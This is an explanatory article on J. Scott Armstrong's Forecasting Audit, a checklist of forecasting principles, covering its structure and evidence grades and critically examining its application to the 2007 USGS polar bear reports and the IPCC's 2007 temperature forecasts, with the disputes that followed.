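# The Forecasting Audit: J. Scott Armstrong's checklist for rating forecasting procedures

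## The forecasting principles and the checklist made from them

The Forecasting Audit is a checklist for rating how a forecast was made. Its first version had 139 items and later ones have 140. Each item is a forecasting principle, meaning a rule for what a forecaster should do under stated conditions, such as "Keep forecasting methods simple" or "Describe your assumptions." A rater reads a document explaining how the forecast was made and judges, on a scale from −2 to +2, how far the forecaster followed or violated each principle that applies. The rater can do this before the outcome is known. J. Scott Armstrong, a professor of marketing at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, drew up the list from the work of several dozen colleagues and published it in 2001. The audit program was free on forecastingprinciples.com.

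Armstrong earned a doctorate in management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1968, then joined Wharton and stayed until 2020, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's obituary, *J. Scott Armstrong, Marketing*. *In memory of Professor J. Scott Armstrong*, the International Institute of Forecasters' obituary, names him as a founder of the institute, the *Journal of Forecasting* and the *International Journal of Forecasting*. He died on 28 September 2023, aged 86.

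The audit is meant to help managers judge forecasts before the outcomes are known. A manager who receives a forecast of sales three years out usually can't tell whether the number is any good, and the decision is made long before the sales figures come in. In *Standards and Practices for Forecasting*, Armstrong (2001) argued that the manager can instead find out whether the forecaster worked in a way that was reasonable for the situation. This assumes that better procedures give more accurate forecasts, at least on average. Armstrong offered evidence for that assumption principle by principle, and some principles have much more evidence than others.

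### How the list came together

Armstrong summarized the research on forecasting methods in a 1978 book, which had a second edition in 1985. The larger Forecasting Principles Project began in the mid-1990s. *Global Warming* (Green and Armstrong 2007) reports that the project involved 40 experts who wrote up the findings and 123 reviewers, and that the summarizing alone took four years. (Kesten Green, then at Monash University in Australia, was Armstrong's co-author on both of the audits that later drew attention.) The project produced the handbook *Principles of Forecasting*, which Armstrong edited. In its chapter "Standards and Practices for Forecasting", he condensed the other chapters into 139 principles, leaving out some that concern only a single method. The underlying studies came from fields as different as weather, medicine, finance and demography, because Armstrong and his colleagues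 wanted rules that would hold for any forecasting problem.

The chapter went through three years of review. Armstrong put the full text online with a plea for comments and presented versions of it at five academic conferences. More than 36,000 people visited the site in that time, but the careful reading that twenty experts gave the draft is better evidence of review.

### Why 139 rules and not five

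Armstrong expected readers to object to a list of 139 principles. He replied that nobody needs all of them at once, since nearly every principle holds only under certain conditions. He thought a book on "The Five Principles Used by Successful Forecasters" would mislead people because no five rules could suit every situation.

Some of the principles would be bad advice for certain forecasters without their conditions. Under principle 13.24, forecasters should avoid error measures that a few extreme values can dominate, but Armstrong advises people forecasting floods or hurricanes to ignore it because they care about those extremes. Principle 7.4 is "Do not forecast cycles", with an exception for cycles that a contract or a physical or biological law guarantees, if the forecaster also has a good idea of their timing.

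A person has to decide which principles are relevant to each forecast, and some principles conflict. Principle 10.2 is "Use all important variables", while 7.1 is "Keep forecasting methods simple". Armstrong wrote that the forecaster must strike a balance, citing three studies which suggest that two or three variables are usually enough for an econometric model (a statistical model that relates an outcome to its presumed causes). This guidance helps, but it doesn't specify how many variables a given forecast should have.

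The principles fall into 16 categories, which are arranged in five groups that roughly follow the order of forecasting work. A principle's number begins with its category number, so 14.6 is the sixth principle in category 14.

| Group | Categories, with the number of principles in each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | 1 Setting objectives (5); 2 Structuring the problem (7) | 12 |
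| Obtaining information | 3 Identifying data sources (5); 4 Collecting data (6); 5 Preparing data (8) | 19 |
| Implementing methods | 6 Selecting methods (10); 7 Implementing methods in general (7); 8 Judgmental methods (8); 9 Quantitative methods (5); 10 Quantitative models with explanatory variables (9); 11 Integrating judgmental and quantitative methods (5); 12 Combining forecasts (10) | 54 |
| Evaluating methods | 13 Evaluating methods (32); 14 Assessing uncertainty (13) | 45 |
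| Using forecasts | 15 Presenting forecasts (5); 16 Learning that will improve procedures (4) | 9 |

Nearly a quarter of the principles are in Category 13, on how to test and compare forecasting methods, while the category on setting objectives has only five.

### One principle taken apart

Every entry has five fields: a description, a purpose, the conditions under which the principle applies, the strength of the evidence and its source. Principle 1.4 is "Consider whether the events or series can be forecasted".

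Under this principle, the forecaster considers whether a formal procedure would do better than the current one or a naive benchmark. The common benchmark is the no-change, or naive, forecast, which assumes that the future value will equal the present one. Armstrong gives the example of the stock market, where formal procedures do not make short-term forecasts more accurate unless the forecaster has inside information.

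The purpose of this principle is to save money, because a forecaster who cannot beat the benchmark should stop paying to try. Forecasters should not use formal methods in areas where earlier research shows they are unlikely to help, unless those methods match the current method's accuracy at a lower cost. Armstrong rated the strength of evidence as "strong empirical support". He cited Alfred Cowles's 1933 paper, "Can stock market forecasters forecast?", and the many later studies in which forecasters also failed to beat the market.

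All of that evidence is about share prices. It is enough to show that forecasters fail to predict some series, so the question is worth asking, but it doesn't help decide which other series behave like share prices. A rater who applies principle 1.4 to a forecast of animal numbers has to get that knowledge elsewhere.

### The grades of evidence

The fourth field deserves the closest reading because its grades vary so much. The highest grades go to principles with strong empirical evidence. Principle 11.5 is to use "judgmental bootstrapping" instead of experts' own forecasts. An analyst infers the rules behind an expert's judgments, writes them as a simple model, and uses the model to forecast. The model was more accurate than the expert in eight comparisons, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Principle 14.6 is "Describe reasons why the forecasts might be wrong". In 16 studies, this kind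 of exercise, such as assigning one member of a group to attack the forecast, reduced overconfidence but didn't remove it.

The next principles have some, weak or only indirect evidence, and the ones after them depend on opinion. Armstrong used "received wisdom" where the vast majority of experts agree, and "common sense" where it is hard to imagine that things could be otherwise. Only one principle, 14.10, is graded "speculation". It advises forecasters to widen prediction intervals, the ranges in which an outcome should fall with a stated probability, by a safety factor. There is evidence that forecasters make these intervals too narrow, but the remedy is speculative.

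The grades don't form a strict ranking, and many entries have two of them. Received wisdom is the main support for principle 6.1, which is to list the criteria for choosing a method before evaluating any. But strong evidence refutes received wisdom under principle 9.3, "Do not use 'fit' to develop the model". Most experts used to believe that a model that fit past data closely would also forecast well, but it may still forecast badly. Since expert agreement was wrong there, it is hard to know how far to trust it for principles that nobody has tested.

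Green and Armstrong count 31 of the 140 principles as strongly supported by empirical evidence. This is consistent with the 2001 chapter, where about thirty entries have a similar grade. The share varies by topic. Half of the ten principles on selecting methods have strong support, but only three of the 32 on evaluating methods do, and none of the nine on using forecasts. Armstrong wrote "None" under "source of evidence" for 19 of the 32 evaluation principles.

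In *Polar Bear Population Forecasts*, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2008) ranked received wisdom as the weakest evidence and studies that compare methods as the strongest, ideally studies that test the methods on outcomes the forecaster doesn't yet know. An untested principle could stay on the list if it seemed self-evident and no evidence contradicted it. Armstrong had also noticed that forecasters often ignore common sense, which is a decent reason to write it down. In *Forecasting Principles*, Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) compared the list to the safety checklist for a commercial airliner.

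Armstrong and Green added a medical example in *Forecasting Methods and Principles*. Hospitals in eight cities adopted a 19-item checklist for a procedure, and deaths in the following month fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients. This is a fair argument for putting obvious steps on a list, although the forecasting checklist is much longer, with 139 items. The example doesn't address whether an obvious step should count as much in a score as a well-tested one.

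### Revisions and the website

Armstrong meant the list to change as research came in, and by 2007 it had 140 principles. The added one appears to be a principle on uncertainty, in which the forecaster sets a minimum and a maximum and asks experts how likely the outcome is to fall between them. Green and Armstrong list it, and the 2001 chapter has nothing like it. The wording of other principles also changed. For example, "Use trimmed means", a rule for averaging several forecasts after discarding the highest and the lowest, became "Use trimmed means, medians, or modes".

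The sharpest revision was to principle 13.29, on tests of statistical significance. Such a test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. In 2001 the principle was "Use statistical significance only to compare the accuracy of reasonable methods", and Armstrong thought the tests could be useful when a researcher had only a small sample of forecasts. In the 2007 list, where it is tagged "Revised", the principle is not to use tests of statistical significance. A researcher who used one to compare two reasonable methods on a small sample would therefore have followed the 2001 principle but violated the 2007 one. Anyone comparing two audits needs to know which list the raters used.

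The current list was on forecastingprinciples.com. In a 2013 commentary for The Washington Times, Armstrong still referred readers to the site's free program, which anyone could use to audit a forecasting procedure. The site was called Principles of Forecasting, like the handbook. At about that time, its home page had separate menu items for the principles, the checklist and the Forecasting Audit. It also offered a forecasting dictionary, interest groups on subjects from crime to tourism, and a principle of the day. Armstrong and Green directed the site. Wharton's marketing department sponsored it for the first nine years, and the International Institute of Forecasters took over in July 2006. In 2018 Armstrong and Green referred readers to a newer and much shorter "Methods Checklist" in the site's top menu. It is unclear whether the audit program is still available in 2026, three years after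 Armstrong's death.

### Better procedures, and protection in court

Armstrong wanted forecasters to go through the checklist before they settled on a procedure, so that they could use it to find improvements. He suggested using outsiders, from another department or organization, for an audit afterwards, and he advised forecasters to keep a notebook or computer log of how they chose their methods. The main aims were more accurate forecasts, better estimates of uncertainty and more sensible use of forecasts by decision makers.

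The other aim was legal protection. To Armstrong's knowledge, nobody had ever won a lawsuit against a forecaster merely because a forecast was wrong, but some people had won by showing that the forecaster departed from best practice. In his clearest example, from Britain, the oil company Esso was negotiating with a man named Mardon, who was to own and operate a filling station, and told him that it would sell 200,000 gallons a year by the third year. Esso had assumed that the pumps would face the road. After a zoning hearing, it had to redesign the station so that drivers could not see the pumps from the road, but it kept the same estimate. Sales fell far short and Mardon went out of business. Esso sued him for unpaid bills, he countersued, and he won because the court found that Esso had misrepresented the facts.

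The closest principle in the checklist is 15.3, "Describe your assumptions", which Armstrong thought important where assumptions may change. But the case is weak support for the general claim. Of the three other cases Armstrong described, one was settled, and in two the US government eventually won against people who had relied on its forecasts, helped both times by the lack of a contract. A forecaster finally lost in only one of the four cases, and the decision was based on misrepresentation. Armstrong concluded only that a forecaster without a contract to provide forecasts is unlikely to be liable, and that a forecaster with one has a good defense in a record of reasonable practice.

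### How little of the list was in use

When the list came out, most of it was missing from forecasting textbooks. Armstrong and Green cite James Cox and David Loomis, who reviewed 17 textbooks and found that the typical book mentioned 19% of the principles, or about 26 of the 139. Leonard Tashman and James Hoover found that forecasting software packages ignored about half. Armstrong and Green treat such figures as a sign that knowledge was going to waste. But some textbook authors may have known the missing principles and thought them not worth a student's time, and the percentages can't show which explanation is right. The four reviewers also had some connection to the list, since Armstrong thanks all of them for suggestions on his chapter.

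Ignorance can't fully explain why forecasters don't follow the principles. Armstrong showed early versions to business forecasters in Philadelphia in 1997 and to academics in London in 1998, and gave both audiences a questionnaire. They agreed with nearly all of the principles but reported that hardly anyone followed them.

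## How an audit is carried out, shown on two polar bear reports

In February 2005 the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, petitioned the US Fish and Wildlife Service to list the polar bear as a threatened species. The case for listing rested on forecasts, because polar bears were not scarce then and their numbers were widely thought to have grown since governments restricted hunting. The US Geological Survey (USGS), a federal science agency, produced nine reports on the question in 2007. Armstrong, Green and the astrophysicist Willie Soon audited two of them, and the management journal *Interfaces* published the audit in 2008.

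### Choosing the documents and the raters

Armstrong and colleagues first searched the 444 separate works cited in the nine reports for evidence that anyone had validated the forecasting methods, and found none. They then chose the two reports that they thought most strongly supported the listing.

Steven Amstrup, Bruce Marcot and David Douglas wrote the first report (the "Amstrup report"), which covers polar bears throughout the Arctic. They took sea ice projections from general circulation models, which are computer simulations of the climate based on physical equations and estimated parameters. They put the projections into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached to the links. For each of four Arctic regions, the network gave the probability that bears would be more numerous than now, equally numerous, fewer, rare or extinct.

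Christine Hunter and five colleagues wrote the second report (the "Hunter report"), on polar bears in the southern Beaufort Sea off Alaska and Canada. Biologists had caught, marked and recaptured bears there, and Hunter's group estimated how survival and breeding varied with the sea ice. They combined these estimates with projections of future ice in about 10,000 simulations, according to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Polar Bear-Climate Connection Supported by New Study* (2009).

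The auditors rejected the ice projections as invalid, but they audited the bear forecasts anyway, assuming for the sake of argument that the ice would shrink as projected. Most of the ratings therefore assess how the reports derived bear forecasts from ice projections.

The procedure calls for two or more raters. The three authors did the rating themselves, and none of them was a biologist. Soon was a co-author of a 2007 paper on polar bears that the audit cites against both reports. The work began in late September 2007, when the State of Alaska hired the auditors to assess the forecasts and paid them $9,998. They disclosed the fee and wrote that nobody funded the later work on the article. Alaska opposed the listing, as Amstrup pointed out in a note for Andrew Revkin's New York Times blog, reposted as *Steven C. Amstrup, USGS, rebutts Armstrong et al. in Interfaces* (2009). None of this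 makes a rating wrong, but it is a good reason for a second audit by people with no stake in the matter. The auditors invited others to do so and asked them to declare possible sources of bias.

### Rating the principles

The auditors first set aside the principles that didn't apply, 24 of the 140 for the Amstrup report and 35 for the Hunter report. Some of these choices are easy to understand. They dropped all eight principles on judgmental methods for the Hunter report, which used a statistical model, but only one of the eight for the Amstrup report, which relied on an expert's opinions. Their treatment of Principle 13.26 is more puzzling. It calls for an out-of-sample test, which checks the method on data that the forecasters didn't use to build or adjust it. The auditors found that Hunter's group had violated this principle, but set it aside for Amstrup's without giving a reason. Readers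 can only work out which principles were dropped by elimination.

Each of the three auditors then rated the remaining principles alone. The audit program summarizes each principle and the strength of the evidence for it. The auditor enters a number from −2 to +2, or marks the principle as not rated if the document gives too little information. The auditors compared their ratings, discussed the differences and went through two more rounds, after which they agreed on everything. They reported that their first-round ratings were substantially in agreement but gave no figure.

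When the auditors had trouble agreeing, they moved the rating toward 0. The effect of this apparent leniency on the results is hard to see. The published tally has no neutral category, so either no rating ended at 0 or the auditors counted the zeros under another category. A rating that moved from −2 to −1 presumably became "apparently violated", and anyone who adds up the violations will still count it.

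### Asking the forecasters and publishing the ratings

On 27 November 2007 the auditors sent a draft to Amstrup and the others who wrote the two reports, asking for missing information and for evidence against any rating that seemed wrong. Amstrup replied three days later that they all declined to comment in advance, but that the auditors could suggest them to the journal as referees. Their refusal was understandable, since an opponent of the listing had hired the auditors, but it left 41 ratings blank across the two reports. Amstrup and his colleagues could probably have filled in some of these with a short letter.

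The last step is to publish the ratings. An appendix lists the relevant principles for each report, grouped by the outcome the auditors gave them. It leaves out the numerical ratings from −2 to +2 and the raters' separate first-round scores, so readers can't calculate how well the raters agreed. The auditors also explained only a handful of the 73 violations they found in the Amstrup report and 13 of the 80 in the Hunter report.

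Even so, the lists are detailed enough to reveal some odd ratings. The auditors judged that Hunter's group violated principle 9.5, "Update models frequently", by leaving out data for 2006, the latest year available, yet credited the group with following principle 4.6, "Obtain the most recent data". The auditors also cited a lack of information for not rating the Hunter report on principle 6.4, which favors quantitative methods over qualitative ones, although the report's forecast came from thousands of computer simulations. These ratings suggest that the auditors weren't equally careful with every item on the long list, though correcting them would barely change the totals.

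### The tally, and what to divide by

| Outcome | Amstrup report | Hunter report |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly violated | 41 | 61 |
| Apparently violated | 32 | 19 |
| Not rated | 26 | 15 |
| Followed | 17 | 10 |
| All relevant principles | 116 | 105 |
| Violated, as a share of relevant principles | 63% | 76% |
| Violated, as a share of rated principles | 81% | 89% |

The last two rows differ only in the denominator. The Amstrup report had 73 clear or apparent violations, which is 63% of the 116 relevant principles. The auditors couldn't rate 26 of those principles, and 73 is 81% of the remaining 90.

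Dividing by the number of rated principles counts only those the raters reached a verdict on, so a missing detail isn't treated as evidence of either a violation or good practice. But the percentage then depends on what the forecasters chose to write down. Their score improves if they describe their good steps and omit the bad ones.

Dividing by all the relevant principles avoids rewarding a report for leaving out information. Armstrong and colleagues did this when they wrote that the Amstrup report properly applied 15% of the relevant principles and the Hunter report 10%. Those figures are correct, but a reader could easily conclude that Amstrup's group violated the other 85%. The auditors found that it violated 63%, and whether it properly applied the remaining 22% is unknown.

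A range is more informative. If Amstrup's group had followed all 26 of the principles that the auditors couldn't rate, they would have followed 43 of 116, or 37%. If they had followed none of them, the figure would stay at 15%. For the Hunter report the range is 10% to 24%. So the missing information couldn't give either report a good score, provided that the other ratings are right.

### Ratings in dispute

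The USGS authors disputed the ratings in *Rebuttal of "Polar bear population forecasts"* (Amstrup, Caswell and colleagues, 2009), published in the same journal. They wrote that the auditors were mistaken or misleading on every claim, and attributed the alleged violations to errors by the auditors or to misconceptions about the Arctic, polar bear biology or statistics. They also called the principles too ambiguous and subjective for auditing scientific work.

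Principle 1.3 is "Make sure forecasts are independent of politics", where politics includes any organizational bias or pressure. The auditors cited as evidence the header on the title page of all nine reports, "USGS Science Strategy to Support US Fish and Wildlife Service Polar Bear Listing Decision." They would have preferred something like "Forecasts of the polar bear population under alternative policy regimes." They also wrote that the reports made recommendations about the listing.

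Cochran (2008) checked both points in *A Commentary on Polar Bear Population Forecasts*. He found no policy recommendations in either audited report. He did find statements in the abstracts and introductions of all nine reports that the work was meant to inform the decision, and he thought the shared header was probably a formatting requirement. The USGS authors called the charge about recommendations "totally unfounded", in a passage quoted in the blog post *Bear necessities*, and insisted that the agency was strictly independent of the listing decision. Cochran's argument is more convincing than the auditors', because supporting a decision can simply mean supplying information for it, and a header is very weak evidence of bias. The auditors nevertheless described this principle as easy to rate.

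Under principle 7.3, forecasters should be conservative when a situation is uncertain or unstable, moving the forecast toward no change, or toward a long-term trend if there is no reason to expect the trend to end. The auditors argued that the link between ice and bears was uncertain because too much ice can also harm the bears. After a winter of unusually heavy ice in 1973–74, for example, the numbers of bears and ringed seals in the eastern Beaufort Sea fell sharply. The auditors thought a modest rise in the bear population was likely in the near future because hunting restrictions remained in place, and that it was best to assume no long-term trend.

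The condition about reasons to expect a change is hard to apply here. The USGS researchers had a reason, since the bears hunt from sea ice and the ice was shrinking. The auditors had also agreed to assume, for the audit, that it would keep shrinking. A rater will see either a reason to depart from the trend or an extreme forecast, depending on whether they find the biology convincing, and Principle 7.3 gives no way to tell which judgment is right.

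Goodwin (2008), in *Unscientific Forecasts and Wise Decisions*, argued that someone could accept the auditors' no-change forecast and still think the bears need protection. A no-change forecast concerns the middle of the range of possible outcomes. When uncertainty grows, that range should widen, which increases the chance of a severe decline. Goodwin compared this to a nuclear power plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown in 20 years, which few people would tolerate near their town.

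Principle 8.5 is "Obtain forecasts from heterogeneous experts", but the Amstrup report relied on only one. The auditors regarded its formulas as unaided expert judgment, Armstrong's term for predictions that experts make without tested forecasting procedures, even if the predictions are written as equations. Cochran, who shared some of this concern, counted 36 author credits across the nine reports but only 17 different people. Amstrup was credited on six of the reports.

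Amstrup, Marcot and Douglas (2008) acknowledged the limitation in the published version of their study, *A Bayesian network modeling approach to forecasting the 21st century worldwide status*, though not in response to the audit. They called their model "first-generation". They didn't expect more experts to change the outlook fundamentally, because everyone accepts that polar bears depend on sea ice and the ice was disappearing faster than the models suggested. This argument is reasonable for the direction of change but much weaker for the size and timing of the decline, because experts who agree about the direction can still differ a lot on those.

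The size matters because the Amstrup report's most quoted number is a loss of two-thirds of the world's polar bears by mid-century. The auditors noticed that a simpler model in the same report gave an average decline of only 17% by 2050, and 22% in the scenario with the least ice. They could find no clear link between the network's probabilities and the two-thirds figure, and concluded that Amstrup and his colleagues had derived it informally.

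However, the simpler model tracked only how many bears the remaining habitat could support, while the network also included other pressures on the population. The network can also yield a large total if one counts all the bears as lost in regions where "extinct" is the most likely outcome. That total can be far from the average expected loss because it ignores the chance that some bears survive there. The auditors were right that readers needed the calculation explained. Since the probabilities came from one expert's judgment, the objection under principle 8.5 also applies to the two-thirds figure.

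Hunter's group used five years of observations to relate bear survival to the number of ice-free days. The first three years, 2001 to 2003, had more ice than 2004 and 2005. Under principles 4.2 (reliable information) and 4.4 (obtaining all the important data), the auditors objected that nobody can estimate a causal relationship in a complex situation from five data points. They added that the population showed no apparent harm in 1987, 1993 and 1998, which each had more than 150 ice-free days, compared with 135 in 2004–2005.

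This is the auditors' best criticism. Catching more bears each year improves the estimate of survival for that year, but it doesn't add more years to compare, which is what estimating the relationship with ice requires. Goodwin agreed that estimating a causal relationship from five observations is inadvisable in any field. The biologists did have other reasons to expect less ice to hurt bears, mainly that bears need it to reach their prey. Those reasons support the direction of the effect, but the 10,000 simulations also required an estimate of its size. The auditors' suggested remedy was less convincing. They proposed estimating bear populations in much warmer and colder periods of the past, although they had just said that even present populations are hard to estimate.

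### What the commentators made of the audit

*Interfaces* printed three commentaries alongside the audit. Goodwin was the most sympathetic to its method. He noted that 31 of the 40 experts behind the principles worked mainly in business or economic forecasting and that none had a main interest in the natural sciences. But he found no fundamental difference between the two kinds of forecasting, and he thought the critique of the polar bear forecasts compelling. He disagreed about the decision, arguing that a forecast, good or bad, can't show whether to list a species unless someone also weighs the consequences.

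Cochran accepted that both reports violated several principles, but he doubted that scientists had ever avoided all violations in projections for a listing decision. He also asked whether earlier violations had led to substantially worse forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues answered that he was judging the reports by standard practice instead of by scientific procedures. Their reply is partly fair, since common practice can be bad, but without scores for other listing studies, nobody can tell whether 15% is unusually low.

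The third commentator, Murphy (2008), a professor at Temple University's business school, thought the auditors wrote "too blithely" about staying independent of politics, because everyone has beliefs that shape their models. He saw the USGS reports as "tribal statements", though possibly from the winning tribe. He also warned that auditing explicit models can make untestable opinions seem more credible, because it is easier to find fault with a written model than with one people carry in their heads.

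### The listing, and the bears since

The auditors had tried to influence the decision before it was made. Armstrong testified at a US Senate hearing on 30 January 2008, and the auditors kept officials at the Department of the Interior informed of their work. In May 2008 the Secretary of the Interior, Dirk Kempthorne, still listed the polar bear as threatened, which legally means likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. Struzik (2009) quotes him as hoping the models' projections were wrong, while relying on them as the best science available. Mongabay's *Study refutes criticism of polar bear listing under the Endangered Species Act* (2009) reported that both the Bush and Obama administrations ruled that the listing could not be used to regulate greenhouse gases, which limited its reach.

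The D.C. Circuit also upheld the listing in *In re Polar Bear Endangered Species Act Listing* (2013), ruling that a model's limits or imperfections are not in themselves a reason to send an agency's decision back. The auditors set a much stricter standard, under which forecasters should properly apply every relevant principle when an important public decision depends on the forecast.

Polar bear numbers don't yet show which forecast is right. The bears are difficult to count, and the Breakthrough Institute has described a dispute over the worldwide estimate kept by the Polar Bear Specialist Group, which is made up of scientists and wildlife managers from the five nations where the bears live. The regional evidence is mixed. A scientist quoted in Science Feedback's *Financial Post publishes misleading opinion* put the decline in Western Hudson Bay at about 30%. By contrast, the population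 in M'Clintock Channel, in the Canadian Arctic, was recovering from an earlier decline, and *Recovery From Reduction* (Dyck, Lukacs and Ware, 2021) estimated it at 716 bears for 2014–16.

In the southern Beaufort Sea, the region the Hunter report covers, fewer cubs are joining the population. In Polar Bears International's *Quest to Protect Polar Bears*, a researcher says this decline and a similar one in Western Hudson Bay match projections. But those projections came from later work on how long bears can go without food, and the researcher helped make them. The auditors forecast that the world's polar bear population would "continue to grow slowly", which fits M'Clintock Channel better than Western Hudson Bay. The earliest forecasts in both USGS reports are for 2045.

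## The audit of the IPCC's temperature forecasts

In the polar bear audit, Armstrong and his colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that Arctic ice would shrink as climate models projected. Earlier in 2007, Green and Armstrong had audited the best-known forecasts from such models, those in that year's report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC to assess climate research. Green and Armstrong knew of no earlier published forecasting audit.

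### From 240 experts to one chapter

Green and Armstrong wanted to audit the forecasts that climate experts trusted most. They identified key people, asked them for more names, and ended up with a list of 240, about 70% of them IPCC authors or reviewers. They asked everyone which scientific article was the source of the most credible forecasts of global average temperature for the rest of the century. Fifty-one people sent useful replies. Eight gave references to support the view that no credible forecast exists, while 42 named a source they trusted, and 30 of those named the IPCC report. (The paper's abstract has 31.)

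Only about one in five people gave a useful reply, and many of those recommended a report they had worked on. The report was still a reasonable choice, because it was the standard reference for governments.

The choice of chapter is more questionable. Green and Armstrong audited Chapter 8 of the volume on physical science, "Climate Models and Their Evaluation", because it had the most useful information on how the IPCC arrived at the temperature forecasts. That makes sense for the principles on testing methods, but less sense for those on presenting forecasts, since the forecasts are in Chapter 10.

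Both men spent many hours reading the chapter, and then each rated it separately in about an hour. They spent roughly 26 seconds on each principle, though they knew the list well because they had helped develop the audit program. They averaged some of their disagreements, rounding toward zero, and marked other principles as not rated. They invited others to repeat the audit, but nobody had done so by the time it was published.

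### Seventy-two violations

The auditors judged 127 of the 140 principles relevant but left 38 of these unrated for lack of information. Of the other 89, they found 72 violated (60 clearly and 12 apparently) and 17 followed.

In their testimony to a committee of the US Congress, *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) reported that the IPCC's procedures violated 81% of "the 89 relevant forecasting principles". But a table in the same testimony lists 127 relevant principles, of which the IPCC followed 17, or 13%. The 81% covers only the 89 principles that were rated, and the violations amount to 57% of all 127.

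### Four violations that the auditors called decisive

Green and Armstrong considered four principles so important that nobody could produce a valid forecast while violating any of them.

On principle 1.4, whether the series can be forecast at all, the auditors argued that when uncertainty is high, forecasting anything other than no change tends to increase the error. They found plenty of it in Chapter 8. Scientists could not yet say which estimates of cloud feedback were most reliable, and in many regions their models understated the daily temperature range by as much as half. The auditors also cited Soon's argument that carbon dioxide plays at most a minor role in climate change, which few climate scientists accepted. The doubts in Chapter 8 are mostly about how much the climate will warm, and where. A scientist can be unsure how strongly clouds will amplify warming and still have good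 reason to expect warming.

For principle 7.1, "Keep forecasting methods simple", the auditors cited a study of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. A simple model using only past values of the series predicted the next three months better than eleven complex models, some of which incorporated laws of physics. All the models predicted poorly beyond that. The study is weak evidence about climate change, because El Niño is a fluctuation within the climate system and three months is a very short time.

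Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeler at NASA, replied to an early version of the audit in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*, a 2007 post on the blog RealClimate. He wrote that forecasting researchers didn't seem to have come across physically based modeling. A purely statistical model gets its relationships from past data, so added complexity can make it more likely to fit noise instead of a real pattern. A general circulation model divides the planet into a three-dimensional grid and uses the equations of physics to calculate winds, heat and moisture in each cell.

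The auditors answered that models containing only physics would all give the same output, and the climate models don't. They called the IPCC's forecasts "the opinions of scientists transformed by mathematics and obscured by complex writing", in other words unaided expert judgment. In *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), two forecasting researchers at Lancaster University, partly agreed. They explained that physics doesn't determine every parameter, so modelers have to estimate some and tune others, and much of the work relies on judgment. But the differences between models show only that part of each model is uncertain, not that the laws of motion and heat are opinions.

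Principle 9.3 is "Do not use 'fit' to develop the model". Green and Armstrong listed it as clearly violated, although they wrote that it was unclear to them how far the models were based on sound data or tested against it. Their evidence was statements in the report that the models fit historical data after adjustment. Schmidt objected that modelers tune mainly to the present-day climate and don't use past temperature changes to make projections. Fildes and Kourentzes were less sure that the models were independent of the historical record, because modelers had refined them to match it. On this evidence, "apparently violated" would have been a fairer rating.

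Principle 13.26 calls for out-of-sample tests. The auditors found no evidence in Chapter 8 on how accurate the models' long-term forecasts were compared with those from other methods. They proposed hiding some years of data from the forecasters, having them forecast from one to 20 years ahead, and comparing the errors with those of the no-change forecast.

Schmidt replied that there had already been a huge amount of out-of-sample testing. Modelers had simulated past climates for which they hadn't tuned their models, such as the last ice age. They had also forecast the effects of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. The Pinatubo forecast is the better example because nobody knew the outcome yet, but it tested the response to a short shock, not to a century of rising carbon dioxide. The auditors wanted a model's errors compared with a benchmark's, and neither example does that. Fildes and Kourentzes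 also found few, if any, formal comparisons of the models' forecasting accuracy. So the auditors had identified a real gap, but they were wrong to suggest that modelers had hardly tested their models.

The audit's conclusion is narrower than Schmidt's summary, that the IPCC's projections "must perforce be wrong". Green and Armstrong expected a no-change forecast to be more accurate than the current predictions, but added that recommending it "does not mean that we believe that climate will not change". They weren't convinced that anyone knew enough to make useful long-term forecasts, and wrote that such forecasting might be possible but nobody had yet demonstrated it. In the abstract they were blunter, giving predictions of warming no more credence than predictions of cooling.

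### Judging a report by one chapter

The IPCC may have followed practices that Chapter 8 doesn't mention. The auditors could mark a principle as not rated in such cases, but they didn't always do so when they should have. They listed "Provide easy access to the data" as clearly violated. Yet when a reader asked for model data in the comments on Schmidt's blog post that July, Schmidt pointed to a server that held the output. They also listed "Present prediction intervals" as clearly violated, although the report's summary for policymakers gave a range of 2.0 to 5.4°C for warming this century under high emissions. Forecasters can argue about whether that range is wide enough.

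The auditors rated principle 1.3, on independence from politics, as clearly violated because of evidence from outside the chapter. This was an article by David Henderson, a former chief economist at the OECD, who argued that non-scientists with policy goals direct the IPCC.

Green and Armstrong (2014), in *Forecasting global climate change*, reported that they had emailed every Chapter 8 author whose address they could find, asking for credible forecasts and the methods behind them. This answers Schmidt's complaint that they seemed to have talked to no climate modelers. The few useful replies referred them to the chapter or to works cited in it. But they had checked the chapter's 788 references only by title, looking for research on forecasting methods, and found none. That is fair evidence that the chapter's authors didn't draw on forecasting research, but it can't show which good practices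 the modelers followed anyway.

### Projections and forecasts

Kevin Trenberth, a lead author of another chapter in the IPCC report, objected that the IPCC doesn't make forecasts. It offers projections, which describe how the climate would change if emissions followed a given path, without predicting which path they will follow.

Green and Armstrong replied that a projection is a conditional forecast. They also counted 37 uses of "forecast" and its derivatives in Chapter 8, and 90 of "predict" and its derivatives. The count is weak evidence, because the chapter also covers tests of climate models on forecasts from days to a year ahead. Their first argument is much stronger, because a claim about what will happen under certain emissions can be tested once the emissions are known. Fildes and Kourentzes recommended testing the models this way. They suspected that climate modelers used the word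 "projection" to avoid the issue of accuracy.

The auditors later changed their position. In the 2011 testimony, they agreed with Trenberth that the IPCC provides scenarios and not forecasts, and criticized the IPCC for this because scenarios "are not a valid forecasting method". A critic can hold either view, but if the IPCC made no forecasts, it is unclear what the 2007 audit rated.

### Testing the no-change forecast

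Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), in *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, ran the kind of test that they had found missing from Chapter 8. They took the global temperature record of the UK Met Office's Hadley Centre from 1850 to 2007, and used each year's temperature as the forecast for every later year, up to a century ahead. The average error was 0.18°C at 20 years and 0.24°C at 50 years. They concluded that even a perfect forecast would probably do little to help policymakers. That conclusion assumes that future temperatures will vary about as much as they did in that period, which the IPCC disputed.

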